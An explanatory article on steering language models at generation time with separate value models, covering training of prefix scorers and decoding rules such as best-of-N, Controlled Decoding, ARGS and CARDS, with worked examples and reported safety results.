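# Steering language models during generation with separate, specialised value models

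## Guiding a model while it writes

Value-guided generation is a family of methods for steering a trained language model as it writes, without changing its weights (the numbers it learned in training). A second model, the value model, reads the unfinished text plus a possible continuation and predicts how good the finished response will be. The system then favours, filters or rejects continuations based on that prediction. Developers use the technique to make responses safer, more accurate or closer to a stated set of values, and they can use a separate value model for each aim. The clearest case so far is in Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025), the technical report on a model that reasons over text and images, where value models for safety, human values and knowledge score each step of a response.

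### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end of the response. The probability of a response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the text before it.

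The prefix is the prompt plus the response so far. Every later probability depends on it, so one early choice can redirect the entire response, and there is no finished response to judge when the model makes that choice.

Reasoning models write a long intermediate text, the reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. In an example from Shanghai AI Lab, a user sends a picture of a snowboarder doing a trick in a city and asks how to improve balance. The trace covers stance, weight shifting and practice methods, and mentions the helmet and the urban setting. The answer then gives the tips and warns that snowboarding in a city carries its own risks. The same model writes both parts in the same way, so a value model can score a prefix that ends partway through either.

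### Changing the weights or changing the choice

Developers usually make a language model follow human preferences by training its weights, and the standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the recipe that OpenAI's InstructGPT established in 2022. Developers first teach the model to answer questions instead of just continuing text. They then collect comparisons in which people pick the better of several responses, and train a reward model to give the preferred response a higher score. Finally, the language model writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring text more probable. The reward model is not used after training, so users interact with the adjusted language model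 alone.

Guidance changes which continuation the system picks without changing the model's weights. In *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) favour this approach because fine-tuning a large model takes a lot of computation and engineering, and because people's values differ too much for any single trained-in compromise to suit everyone. Their method freezes the large model and steers its output with "smaller, specialized models" that score possible continuations. An operator can change the system's behaviour by swapping the scorer, but the scorer has to run every time somebody uses the model.

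The model being guided is called the base model. The term can mislead, because Lambert and many others use it for a model that has only been pretrained, whereas the base model in a guidance experiment has often been through a full course of further training. For example, SafeWork-R1's developers trained it for safety before adding the value models.

### Four kinds of scorer

In an invented example, a woman tells a medical chatbot that her father takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and has a sore back, and asks whether he can have ibuprofen. She adds that he refuses his sleeping tablets, and asks how to hide a double dose in his dinner. A good response warns that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin, refers her to a pharmacist for an alternative, and declines to help with the hidden dose.

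A reward model assigns a single score to a complete response. It would give a lower score to a response that explains how to hide the tablets, but only after the explanation has been written. That is enough for best-of-N, in which the system samples N complete responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

A value model reads a prefix and predicts its value, which Liu and colleagues define as the expected reward of the finished response when the base model continues from that point. Suppose the response has dealt with the ibuprofen and continues: "As for the tablets, the easiest way is". The text contains nothing harmful yet, but if the base model would go on to explain the hidden dose nine times out of ten, and the safety reward is 0 for those responses and 1 for the rest, this prefix has a value of 0.1. If the last few words were "please don't do this" instead, the value should be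 close to 1.

Such a forecast is only possible if the prefix already contains information about the ending. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) offers some evidence that it does. The paper tested linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on unfinished reasoning traces. Before a trace ended, the probes could predict whether the eventual response would be aligned, and even probes trained only on complete traces transferred surprisingly well to partial ones. Earlier predictions were somewhat less confident. A separate value model reads the text and not the activations, so this is only indirect evidence that it can make such forecasts.

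A process reward model scores the individual steps of a reasoning trace, usually for correctness. According to Lambert, the training labels are typically +1 for a correct step, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for an incorrect one. These labels need not reflect whether the whole trace is on the right path. On the warfarin question, a step noting that warfarin slows clotting scores high, and so does a true remark about which foods mask the taste of a crushed tablet. A value model for safety should score the second step low because of where the reasoning is heading.

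Verifiers check whether a response, or a step in it, meets a stated standard, and they need not be neural networks. A short program that looks up ibuprofen and warfarin in a table of drug interactions would be enough for the first half of the question. The second half needs a trained verifier because no such table exists for it. Shanghai AI Lab built trained verifiers for safety, values and knowledge because it found that rules alone were generally insufficient.

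Papers don't always follow these definitions. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) sorts reward models by whether they score the final response or intermediate steps, tool calls and dialogue turns. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, applies "process reward model" to any reward on partial text and notes the similarity to value functions. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, call all such scorers process verifiers and regard value functions as arguably the most principled kind. Lambert describes an outcome reward model as predicting at every token whether the final answer will be correct, which makes it nearly a value model with correctness as its reward. When a paper uses one of these labels, it helps to check what the scorer takes as input and what it predicts.

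### The shared goal

RLHF and value guidance usually aim at the same target. Write x for the prompt, y for a complete response, p for the base model's distribution over responses and q for the distribution after training or guidance. The goal is to choose q so as to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from q. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base model. The KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average, over responses drawn from q, of log(q(y | x) / p(y | x)). It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward only approximates what people want, and because maximising it alone could damage abilities the base model already has, such as writing coherent sentences.

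This problem has an exact solution:

q(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The tilted distribution multiplies the base model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Lambert derives it by first dividing the objective by −β, which turns the problem into minimising the average of log(q/p) − r/β. With Z(x) inserted, that average equals the KL divergence between q and the tilted distribution, minus log Z(x). Since log Z(x) does not depend on q and a KL divergence is never below zero, the best q is the tilted distribution.

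A toy case shows how it behaves. Suppose the base model could give only three responses to the warfarin question.

| Response | Reward | Base model | Tilted, β = 0.5 | Tilted, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers both parts, hidden dose included | 0 | 50% | 18% | 0.01% |
| Refuses everything | 0.5 | 30% | 29% | 1% |
| Warns about ibuprofen, declines the hidden dose | 1 | 20% | 53% | 99% |

At β = 0.5, the average reward rises from 0.35 to about 0.68, with a KL divergence of 0.32, but the harmful response still appears more than one time in six. At β = 0.1, the harmful response almost disappears, but the KL divergence rises to 1.55. The tilt can only reweight responses the base model can already write, so a response with zero probability under the base model stays at zero whatever its reward.

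This sum is easy to do by hand for three responses, but a real model has far too many. If the vocabulary holds 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1000 possible responses of 200 tokens, and Z(x) is a sum over all of them. One way to avoid computing Z(x) is to draw complete responses from the base model and accept each with a probability proportional to exp(r/β). This is correct in principle but can take hopelessly long. Rohatgi and colleagues give a small example in which the base model writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and only strings without a c are acceptable. For strings of 100 letters, about one draw in 400 quadrillion would be accepted.

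Prefix values remove the difficulty. Any prefix that contains a c has a value of zero, and the prefixes that end in a or b have equal values, so a system that knew the values would pick a or b with even odds and finish an acceptable string in 100 steps. The general rule is that the probability of the next token should be proportional to

p(next token | prefix) · V(prefix + next token)

where V is the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways in which the base model might finish the text. With exact values, Rohatgi and colleagues show, this token-by-token procedure samples from the tilted distribution exactly.

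But computing V exactly is typically as intractable as the original problem, so in practice a trained model has to estimate it. Also, many value models, including those of Liu and colleagues and of SafeWork-R1, learn to predict the plain average reward instead of the average of exp(r/β). Guidance with such a model would only approximate the tilted distribution, even if every prediction were perfect.

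### One scorer per dimension

So far the reward has been a single number, which can hide differences between dimensions. In the warfarin question, a response might be excellent on drug interactions and terrible on the hidden dose, but still get a middling blended score. A flat refusal is safe but gives the woman no information about the ibuprofen. Each specialised value model handles only one dimension. The safety model predicts the final safety reward, and the knowledge model predicts the final knowledge reward. The system then combines the scores, using weights that can change from prompt to prompt.

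Shanghai AI Lab describes its version as "multiple specialized value models" that guide the response during generation. In *SafeWork-R1*, a web summary, Wang (2025), one of the project's core leads, calls them "professional value models". Both terms refer to the same specialised scorers, though "professional" could easily suggest a model of professional ethics, such as how doctors or lawyers should behave. The wording may come from the Chinese word zhuanye, which means both "professional" and "specialised". In "value model", "value" has its reinforcement learning sense of expected future reward, not a moral one. SafeWork-R1 also has a value model for a dimension called Value, one of its three, where the word does mean human values.

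### From attribute classifiers to reasoning models

This kind of guidance predates reasoning models. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers steered generation with attribute classifiers, which recognise a property of a text such as its topic or a toxic tone. PPLM (2019) used a classifier's gradients to adjust the language model's internal activations at each step. GeDi (2020) reweighted next-token probabilities with a small language model that had learned to write with and without a given attribute. FUDGE (2021), by Kevin Yang and Dan Klein, trained its classifier on prefixes to predict whether the finished text would have the attribute, which makes it effectively a value model. In 2023 and 2024, methods such as Controlled Decoding and ARGS replaced simple attributes with learned rewards for human preference. Liu and colleagues showed in 2024 that scorers built on the smallest GPT-2, with 124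 million parameters, could raise the reward of GPT-2 models up to twelve times that size. They also used the open Tulu models to guide Mistral-7B-Instruct, raising its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 19.51% to 26.51% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following. Their work also came from the Shanghai laboratory, and both Liu and Zhou are among the contributors to SafeWork-R1, which in 2025 applied several specialised value models at once to a model that reasons before it answers.

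## How a value model learns to score unfinished text

Value models have no ready-made training data, because nobody can determine the right value from half a response. Developers instead score the responses after the base model finishes them.

### What the number means

In symbols, the value of a prefix s, meaning the expected reward of the finished response, is

V(s) = E[r(x, y)], where the base model writes the rest of y from s onwards

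In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) set the reward to zero at every token except the last, so only the finished response is rewarded. If the reward is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, the value of a prefix is the probability that the finished response will be safe. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) train their scorer with this binary reward.

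### One score, many labels

The usual recipe comes from FUDGE. Developers collect prompts and let the base model answer each one, often several times. A reward model or a judge model scores every complete response. The developers then cut each response at every token and give all of the resulting prefixes the same label, namely the score of the complete response. Finally, they adjust the scorer's weights θ to minimise the squared error:

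L(θ) = average over responses of ½ · Σₜ (V_θ(sₜ) − r(x, y))²

Here sₜ is the prefix after t tokens. For a safe/unsafe label, cross-entropy can replace the squared error, and each prefix then contributes −r · log V_θ(sₜ) − (1 − r) · log(1 − V_θ(sₜ)) to the loss.

The labels can be badly wrong for individual prefixes. Take the warfarin question again, and suppose that after "As for the tablets," the base model writes "the easiest way is" 60% of the time and "please don't do this" the other 40%. The second continuation always ends safely, and the first does so one time in ten. The value after "As for the tablets," is therefore 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.46. Now suppose the sampled response happens to be one of the lucky ones:

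| Prefix ends with | Label | True value | Scorer's current prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "As for the tablets," | 1 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| "the easiest way is" | 1 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| "to ask his doctor." (end) | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Counting only these three prefixes, the loss is ½ × (0.25 + 0.49 + 0.01) = 0.375. Training on this response raises all three predictions, including the 0.3, which was already too high.

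Other responses correct this. Of the responses that pass through "the easiest way is", nine in ten carry the label 0. The lucky ones pull the prediction up with a force of 0.7 and the rest pull it down with a force of 0.3, so the net force is 0.1 × 0.7 − 0.9 × 0.3 = −0.2, which is exactly the distance from 0.3 down to the true value of 0.1. The general reason is that the expected squared error of a prediction v splits into two parts:

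E[(v − r)²] = (v − V(s))² + Var(r)

The variance of the reward doesn't depend on v, so the best prediction is the true value, even though the loss never reaches zero. Cross-entropy is also minimised at the true value. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under some regularity conditions, gradient descent on the noisy labels converges to a stationary point of the loss that uses the true values. The proof requires the training responses to come from the base model.

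A long prefix almost never occurs twice in the training data, so the network has to average across similar prefixes, and this works only as well as the network generalises. More samples per prompt help. In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) got better dialogue responses as they increased the number of samples per prompt to four, but a fifth added little. Einbinder and colleagues drew 16 or 24 samples for each of 5,000 prompts.

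Another way to reduce the noise is to use the actual reward as the target only for the complete response. Mudgal and colleagues also trained a scorer this way. Its target at each earlier prefix is the average of its own predictions one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. In the example, once the scorer has learned 0.1 and 1 for the two continuations, the target after "As for the tablets," is 0.46, whichever continuation the training text contains. The training text can therefore come from any source, though the method still needs the base model's next-token probabilities. But a wrong prediction late in the text affects the targets for earlier prefixes.

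When the reward was the length of the response, this second scorer's predictions were much less noisy than the FUDGE-style scorer's. But on held-out pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, both scorers picked the response people preferred about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that had supplied their labels. These responses were complete, so the scorers were less accurate than the reward model even on finished text.

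Developers who use PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that many teams use for RLHF, already have a value model, because PPO trains one alongside the language model to reduce noise in the updates. Most teams then deploy only the language model. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) proposes keeping the value model and using it to guide generation.

### Why a reward model is a poor substitute

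ARGS runs an ordinary reward model on the unfinished text, which is much simpler than training a value model. But a reward model learns from complete responses, so a sentence that breaks off halfway is unlike anything in its training data. Even a reward model that handled fragments well would score only the text written so far, not how the finished response is likely to turn out.

In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well a reward model scores unfinished responses. They took pairs of responses in which people had preferred one, cut both to the same length, and checked whether the model still scored the preferred one higher. It did so for 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

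Those figures are less damning than they look, because even perfect values would score below 100%. Xie and colleagues define "score consistency" to mean that whenever one complete response outscores another, each of its prefixes must outscore the matching prefix of the other. The lucky response above breaks that rule. It is safe, but one of its prefixes is worth only 0.1, and many worse responses have higher-valued prefixes at that stage. And if two responses open with the same five words, no scorer can tell them apart at that point. Nobody knows what percentage an exact value model would reach on this test, so it is hard to say how much of the shortfall is due to the reward model.

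Their remedy, SP-PRM, turns a reward model into a scorer for partial text without new human labels. (The name says process reward model, but the scorer's job is to anticipate the finished response, which makes it closer to a value model.) They take each preference pair, cut both responses at a few random points, and train the scorer to rank the preferred prefix higher:

loss = −w · log σ(score of preferred prefix − score of rejected prefix)

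The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The training method is the standard one for reward models that learn from comparisons, applied here to fragments. As in FUDGE, it uses the judgement of the whole response as the judgement of the part.

The weight w comes from a second, reference reward model. If the reference model scores the rejected response's prefix higher, w is zero and the pair drops out. Otherwise, w is one divided by the entropy of the reference model's preference, so it is larger when that model is more confident. A near-tie gets a weight of about 1.4, and a score gap of 2 gets about 2.7. Short prefixes tend to produce near-ties, so they count for less.

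The filter was essential. With it, dialogue responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, guided chunk by chunk, won or tied against the unguided model 74.3% of the time, up from 68.0% with the original reward model. Without it, the figure was 64.7%, worse than with the original reward model. In one example, a recipe for scrambled eggs with tomatoes ended in "Serve serve serve." Training the scorer to rank fragments by how their full responses turned out apparently led it to give high scores to odd patterns, and the reference model limited this. In at least one of the dialogue experiments, the reference model was also much bigger than the scorer, at 7 billion parameters against 2 billion, so some of the gain may come from imitating a better model.

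Other gains were smaller. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, SP-PRM lowered the share of successful attacks by 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points compared with the same search methods using the original reward model. On school mathematics problems, a 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 54.0% unguided. Guiding it token by token with the original reward model lowered its score to 45.5%, which is probably the paper's clearest sign of the mismatch. SP-PRM only raised the score back to 52.5%. Score consistency barely changed. After training, it was still a little above 55% at 5 tokens and at most 64.7% at 50.

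### What kind of model does the scoring

The most common design is a separate language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Liu, Li and colleagues put a linear layer on a 1-billion-parameter Llama and used it to guide models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. This kind of value model has to process the whole text itself, but it doesn't need access to the base model's internals, so it can be used with another base model.

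Einbinder and colleagues instead attached a three-layer network to the base model's hidden states, the internal activations it already computes as it generates text. For Mistral-7B, this network has roughly 34 million weights and needs far less computation than a second language model, but it works only with the base model it was trained on. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct served as the judge, labelling each response safe or unsafe, and the researchers agreed with its labels in 256 of the 280 cases they checked by hand.

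The scorer ranked responses almost as well early on as at the end. On the Anthropic data, its average score over the first quarter of a response separated safe from unsafe endings with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.96 for the last quarter. (AUC is the chance that a random safe response scores above a random unsafe one.) Some of the early signal presumably came from the prompt. With a cut-off of 0.5, the first-quarter scores still missed about three in ten of the unsafe responses.

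The predicted probabilities were less reliable than the ranking, and were off by 13 to 20 percentage points on average across three datasets. The training loss may partly explain this. Unsafe responses were rare, so the researchers gave them a weight of 0.7 against 0.3 for safe ones, and used a variant of cross-entropy that concentrates on hard examples. With these weights, the noisy labels no longer average out to the true probability. For a prefix that ends safely 90% of the time, the weights alone would lower the best prediction to 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 0.79. This does no harm in a system that only compares candidates, but a system that rejects everything below a fixed value has to allow for it.

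It is also possible to get values without training a scorer at all. Write W(s) for the average of exp(r/β) that exact guidance uses, and suppose somebody has trained a language model p into exactly the tilted distribution q. Training then multiplied each next-token probability by W(s + token) / W(s). Multiply these factors along a prefix and everything cancels except the two ends:

log q(s | x) − log p(s | x) = log W(s) − log W(x)

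So the gap in log-probability between a tuned model and its untuned version shows how much the prefix has raised or lowered the prospects of a good response since the prompt. We can check this against the earlier toy table. At β = 0.5, the tilt raised the probability of the best response from 20% to 53%, a log ratio of 0.97, and cut that of the harmful one from 50% to 18%, a log ratio of −1.02. The two log ratios differ by about 2, and multiplying that by β gives about 1, which is the difference between the two responses' rewards.

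Liu and colleagues call this an implicit value function, and they call a trained scorer an explicit one. They get the tuned model through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. In practice, the tuned model only approximates the tilted distribution. Both models in the pair are usually much smaller than the base model they guide, and for single-token guidance they must share its vocabulary.

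Liu and colleagues found that explicit values worked better for choosing among 30-token chunks, and implicit values for choosing single tokens. They built both kinds of guidance from the same 7-billion-parameter Llama and the same preference data. Choosing among chunks raised Mistral-7B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 19.5% to 26.8% with explicit values, but only to 22.8% with implicit ones. On single tokens, implicit values helped slightly, while explicit ones made the responses so much worse that the researchers did not compute a win rate. They offer no theory for this. One plausible reason is that an explicit scorer's errors are large compared with the difference a single token makes, and that it has to rate many next tokens that never appeared in its training data.

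### Rewards for individual tokens

In *LLMdoctor* (AAAI 2026), Shen, Mao and colleagues try to identify which tokens matter before they train anything. They call the base model the patient and the smaller model that guides it the doctor. They give the patient two instructions, one to be helpful, accurate and polite, and the other to be less helpful and leave out critical information. They then compare the log-probability of each token in a preference dataset under the two instructions. A token with a large gap is important, and a token with a small gap gets a reward of zero. An important token gets a positive reward if it occurs in a preferred response and a negative reward if it occurs in a rejected one.

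That last rule is a bit strange because it uses only the size of the gap. A word that the unhelpful instruction makes more likely still gets a positive reward if it appears in a preferred response.

The doctor then learns a next-token distribution and a value for each prefix. For any two points in a response, the loss trains the doctor's probability of writing the tokens between them to match the ratio of the scores at those points. Each score combines the token rewards so far with the learned value. A response of n tokens thus supplies on the order of n² constraints instead of one label. During generation, the system raises the patient's and the doctor's next-token probabilities to adjustable powers and multiplies them. The learned prefix value is used only in training, so during generation the doctor is more like an implicit value function than a scorer that outputs one number.

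With GPT-4o as judge and half credit for ties, LLMdoctor scored 61.0% against a DPO-trained model on 300 prompts, and 62.1% against GenARM, a 2024 method that also guides token by token. Dropping the constraint between pairs of points lowered the score against DPO to 53.2%. A 7-billion-parameter doctor also guided a 70-billion-parameter patient to a win rate of 82.5% against a fixed 7-billion-parameter reference model, while full DPO training of the large model reached 82.0%. That difference is too small to call a win, but matching DPO without training the large model is still a good result.

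Shen and colleagues argue that competing methods spread one score over a whole response and so end up rewarding words like "and" and "the". This criticism is fair for methods that divide a total among the tokens, but it doesn't apply to a value model that predicts well, because its prediction barely changes at a word that doesn't help predict the ending.

### What goes stale

The value of a prefix depends on which model finishes it and how that model's tokens are sampled. If a developer replaces the base model with one that completes "the easiest way is" harmlessly half the time, the true value rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the old value model's score is wrong. Suppose instead that the base model stays the same and one token decides between the harmful and the harmless ending, with odds of nine to one in favour of the harmful one. At a temperature of 0.7, a common setting that favours likely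 tokens, the chance of the harmless ending drops from 10% to about 4%, and it drops to zero if the software always picks the most likely token.

Scorers have nevertheless worked surprisingly well with base models they weren't trained on. Mudgal and colleagues swapped in larger PaLM 2 models without retraining the scorer, and the scorer still performed about as well as best-of-N. Liu, Li and colleagues trained a scorer on text from a 3-billion-parameter Llama, and it raised the average reward by 11.5 points on a 1-billion-parameter model, 11.8 on the original and 12.8 on an 8-billion-parameter one. Each swap stayed within one model family, and the experiments tested only whether the scorer could choose between candidates, which requires ranking them correctly but doesn't require accurate scores.

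In one test, training the scorer on a different model's responses even helped. Liu, Li and colleagues trained one scorer on responses from the safety-trained Llama-3-8B and another on responses from an uncensored version, then used each to defend the safety-trained model against jailbreaks. Its safety rate rose from 92.9% to 96.1% with the scorer trained on its own responses and to 97.5% with the other. The difference between the scorers amounts to fewer than three of the 200 test prompts, but the uncensored model showed the same pattern with a wider gap, 81.0% against 86.2%. The researchers guess that the uncensored model's responses were more varied. The safety-trained model rarely misbehaves, so its responses give a scorer few examples of misbehaviour.

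Guidance also changes which system finishes the text. The value 0.1 assumes that the unguided base model takes over after "the easiest way is", but a guided system would get another chance to avoid the harmful ending. This assumption is correct for exact sampling from the tilted distribution, because the formula uses W under the unguided model however strong the guidance is. But 0.1 is too pessimistic as a forecast of what the guided system will write. Einbinder and colleagues prove that, if the values are exact, a system that blocks every token below a fixed value is never less likely than the base model to reach a safe ending from the same prefix.

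In practice, guidance can also lead to text the base model would seldom have written, where the scorer has seen few examples. Liu, Li and colleagues therefore train in rounds. They train a first scorer on the base model's responses, use it to guide the base model, score the new responses and train again on those. In dialogue, the second round raised the average reward from about 2.8 to 3.1, and a third added only 0.05. In summarisation, the extra training raised it only from 4.25 to 4.3. Each round requires sampling and scoring a fresh set of responses. The new scorer is also trained on text produced at a particular guidance strength, so increasing that strength later again leads to text unlike its training examples.

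## From scores to choices

A value model outputs a number, and a decoding rule turns that number into a choice of text. The same value model can lead to different responses under different rules. Suppose the base model has three possible next tokens, A, B and C. Without steering, it picks A half the time, although A has the lowest value. The last four columns of the table show what several rules would do.

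| Token | Base probability | Value | Best-of-2 | Reweighted, strength 2 | Reweighted, only A and B scored | ARGS score, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1.1 |

### Whole responses

Best-of-N samples N complete responses independently and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. If each token in the example ended the response, best-of-2 would return A only when both samples were A, with probability 0.5² = 0.25, and C whenever at least one sample was C, with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

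Here the reward model scores only finished text, so it doesn't have to predict how a response will continue. The responses also stay fairly close to what the base model would have written. Mudgal and colleagues use log N − (N − 1)/N as an upper bound on the KL divergence, which gives 0.6 for N = 4 and 3.2 for N = 64.

The main drawbacks are extra computation and delay. The base model writes N responses, the system discards all but one, and the user sees nothing until the last response is finished. A large N also gives the system more chances to pick a response that the reward model scores too highly.

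### Reweighting every token

Controlled Decoding, the method of Mudgal and colleagues, can act on each token. It multiplies the base model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the value:

q(token | prefix) ∝ p(token | prefix) · exp(λ · V(prefix + token))

The system then draws a token at random from q. The number λ sets the strength of the guidance, and λ = 0 leaves the base model unchanged. With λ = 2, the three tokens get weights of 0.5 · e^0.4 = 0.75, 0.3 · e^1.2 = 1.00 and 0.2 · e^1.8 = 1.21. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.25, 0.34 and 0.41. The average value of the drawn token rises from 0.46 to 0.62.

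Controlled Decoding only approximates the exact rule for the tilted distribution, because V is the plain average reward. Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 0.5, and another leads to 0 or 1 with equal odds. Both have a value of 0.5, so Controlled Decoding scales their probabilities by the same factor. At the same strength, the exact rule favours the riskier token by a factor of about 1.5, because the average of e^0 and e^2 is about 4.2, while e^1 is about 2.7. Mudgal and colleagues prove that their formula is optimal for a narrower objective, which weighs the gain in value at each token against the KL divergence at that token.

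A more practical problem is that a separate value model has to evaluate every possible next token, and a vocabulary can hold 100,000 of them. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) scores only the k tokens that are most likely under the base model and gives every other token the average of their values. In the example with k = 2, the value model scores A and B, and C gets their average of 0.4. C therefore stays at a probability of 0.20, although it is the best token of the three.

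With this shortcut, Value Augmented Sampling nearly matched best-of-128 using about a sixth of the computation, winning 49% of comparisons in a 2024 summarisation test judged by GPT-4. It needs only the base model's next-token probabilities, not its weights, so Han and colleagues could apply it through OpenAI's interface to improve GPT-3.5's use of tools.

Einbinder and colleagues more recently tested Controlled Decoding with their own value model. At a strength of 0.2, it raised the share of harmless responses from 84% to 90.5% on Anthropic's data and from 76% to 79.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, another set of safety prompts. The standard errors were 2 to 3 percentage points, so the second gain could be noise. A strength of 0.2 is very mild, since it favours a token of value 1 over one of value 0 by a factor of 1.22, but the system applies it at every token.

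### Adding a score and taking the maximum

ARGS uses a sum instead of a product. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, take the k most likely next tokens and compute

score(token) = LM(token | prefix) + w · r(prefix + token)

ARGS scores each candidate token as LM + w × r and picks the token with the highest score. LM is the base model's output for the token, w is a weight, and r is the output of a reward model that reads the unfinished text, though a value model can replace the reward model. If LM is a probability and w = 1, the three tokens score 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1, so ARGS always picks C, which scores 1.1. A random version instead samples from the k tokens, giving higher-scoring tokens a higher probability.

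The ARGS paper defines LM only as the model's "assigned output", which could mean the probability or the log-probability. Einbinder and colleagues use the probability. With log-probabilities, the scores become −0.49, −0.60 and −0.71, and ARGS picks A instead. At w = 1.5, the weight that Khanov and colleagues used for a 7-billion-parameter Llama, both versions pick C. The log version picks the most likely token after exponential reweighting with λ = w.

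Adding the value to a token's probability, rather than to its log-probability, does much less to preserve fluency. A token with a probability of 0.001 and a value of 0.9 scores 0.901, while a token with a probability of 0.6 and a value of 0.2 scores only 0.8. With log-probabilities, the unlikely token would score far lower than the likely one. With probabilities, only the restriction to the top k tokens keeps very unlikely words out of the text.

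In Khanov and colleagues' tests, a higher weight increased the average reward up to a point and then reduced it, and large weights made the text less coherent. Increasing k from 10 to 40 changed little, so a smaller k can save computation, since the scorer runs k times for every token generated.

### Blocks and beams

Controlled Decoding can also choose among longer stretches of text. The base model samples K blocks of M tokens from the same prefix. The system keeps the block with the highest value and repeats the process from there. If M covers the whole response, this is best-of-K. With shorter blocks, the system can show text to the user after each choice.

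Choosing among candidate blocks can take far fewer samples than choosing among whole responses. When the reward was response length, six candidates per block gave about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. On helpfulness and harmlessness, token-by-token guidance helped little and choosing blocks helped substantially, though neither matched best-of-K. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) compared methods by the lowest of several rewards on 1,024 prompts, and found that four candidates per 16-token block beat best-of-16.

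That comparison makes blocks look slightly better than they are. The system chooses again at every block, so the bound on the KL divergence applies to each block and the total grows with response length. For 256 tokens in blocks of 16, with four candidates each, the bound is about 10, compared with 1.8 for best-of-16. Mudgal and colleagues limited their comparisons to values below 10 because they expected heavy overfitting to the reward beyond that. They also found that longer blocks, up to the 32 tokens they tried, gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence.

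Chunk-level beam search keeps several prefixes at once. With two beams and two continuations each, the base model writes four blocks, and the system keeps the best two resulting prefixes. It can therefore keep an early block that looks slightly worse but leads to a better continuation.

Always choosing the option with the highest value can fail even when the values are exact. Rohatgi and colleagues construct an example in which the base model writes 20 random digits, each 0 or 1. A response that starts with 1 always earns 1/512. A response that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and otherwise earns nothing. The value of a first digit of 1 is therefore 1/512, and the value of a first digit of 0 is 1/1024. A system that always takes the higher value picks 1 and earns 1/512. One that samples in proportion to the values picks 0 a third of the time, and the later values then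 lead it to the full reward, so it earns about 1/3 on average. Beam search doesn't help much, because even 500 beams would all start with 1 by the tenth digit. The values measure what the base model would earn without guidance, and it would almost never end with ten zeros, though a guided system can easily do so.

### Rejecting segments

Another option is to write one segment at a time and redo it if the score is too low. In CARDS, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, do this as follows:

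1. The base model writes until it becomes unsure about the next token, or until the segment reaches a limit such as 32 tokens.
2. A reward model scores the text so far, including the new segment.
3. If the score reaches a threshold, the system accepts the segment. If not, it accepts it with probability exp((score − threshold) / β).
4. After a rejection, the base model tries again from the same point.

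Entropy, −Σ p · log p over all possible next tokens, measures how unsure the model is. It is zero when the model is certain, and 1.03 for the three-token example. The number β sets how strictly the threshold applies. With β = 0.5, a segment that scores 0.5 below the threshold still passes 37% of the time, and as β approaches zero the threshold becomes a strict cut-off. The threshold rises as the response grows, because longer prefixes tend to score higher.

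CARDS uses an ordinary reward model instead of a value model. Li and colleagues argue that a language model tends to be uncertain about the next token at the start of a new thought, so segments that end there are complete enough for a reward model to score. In their tests, the scores of such segments correlated strongly with the scores of the full responses. But *TreeBoN* (2024) reports little correlation for responses longer than 128 tokens when the reward model has read only the first third, even if the segments are chosen this way. The method may therefore work only for short responses.

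With a 7-billion-parameter Llama, CARDS took 76 minutes to generate a hundred responses, while best-of-20 and ARGS each took nearly four hours. For each response, CARDS needed 833 passes through the base model and 39 through the reward model, compared with 2,560 and 20 for best-of-20, and 128 and 5,120 for ARGS. The effect on safety was much smaller. The success rate of attacks on AdvBench fell from 100% to 93% for this model, and from 71% to 63% for Mistral-7B.

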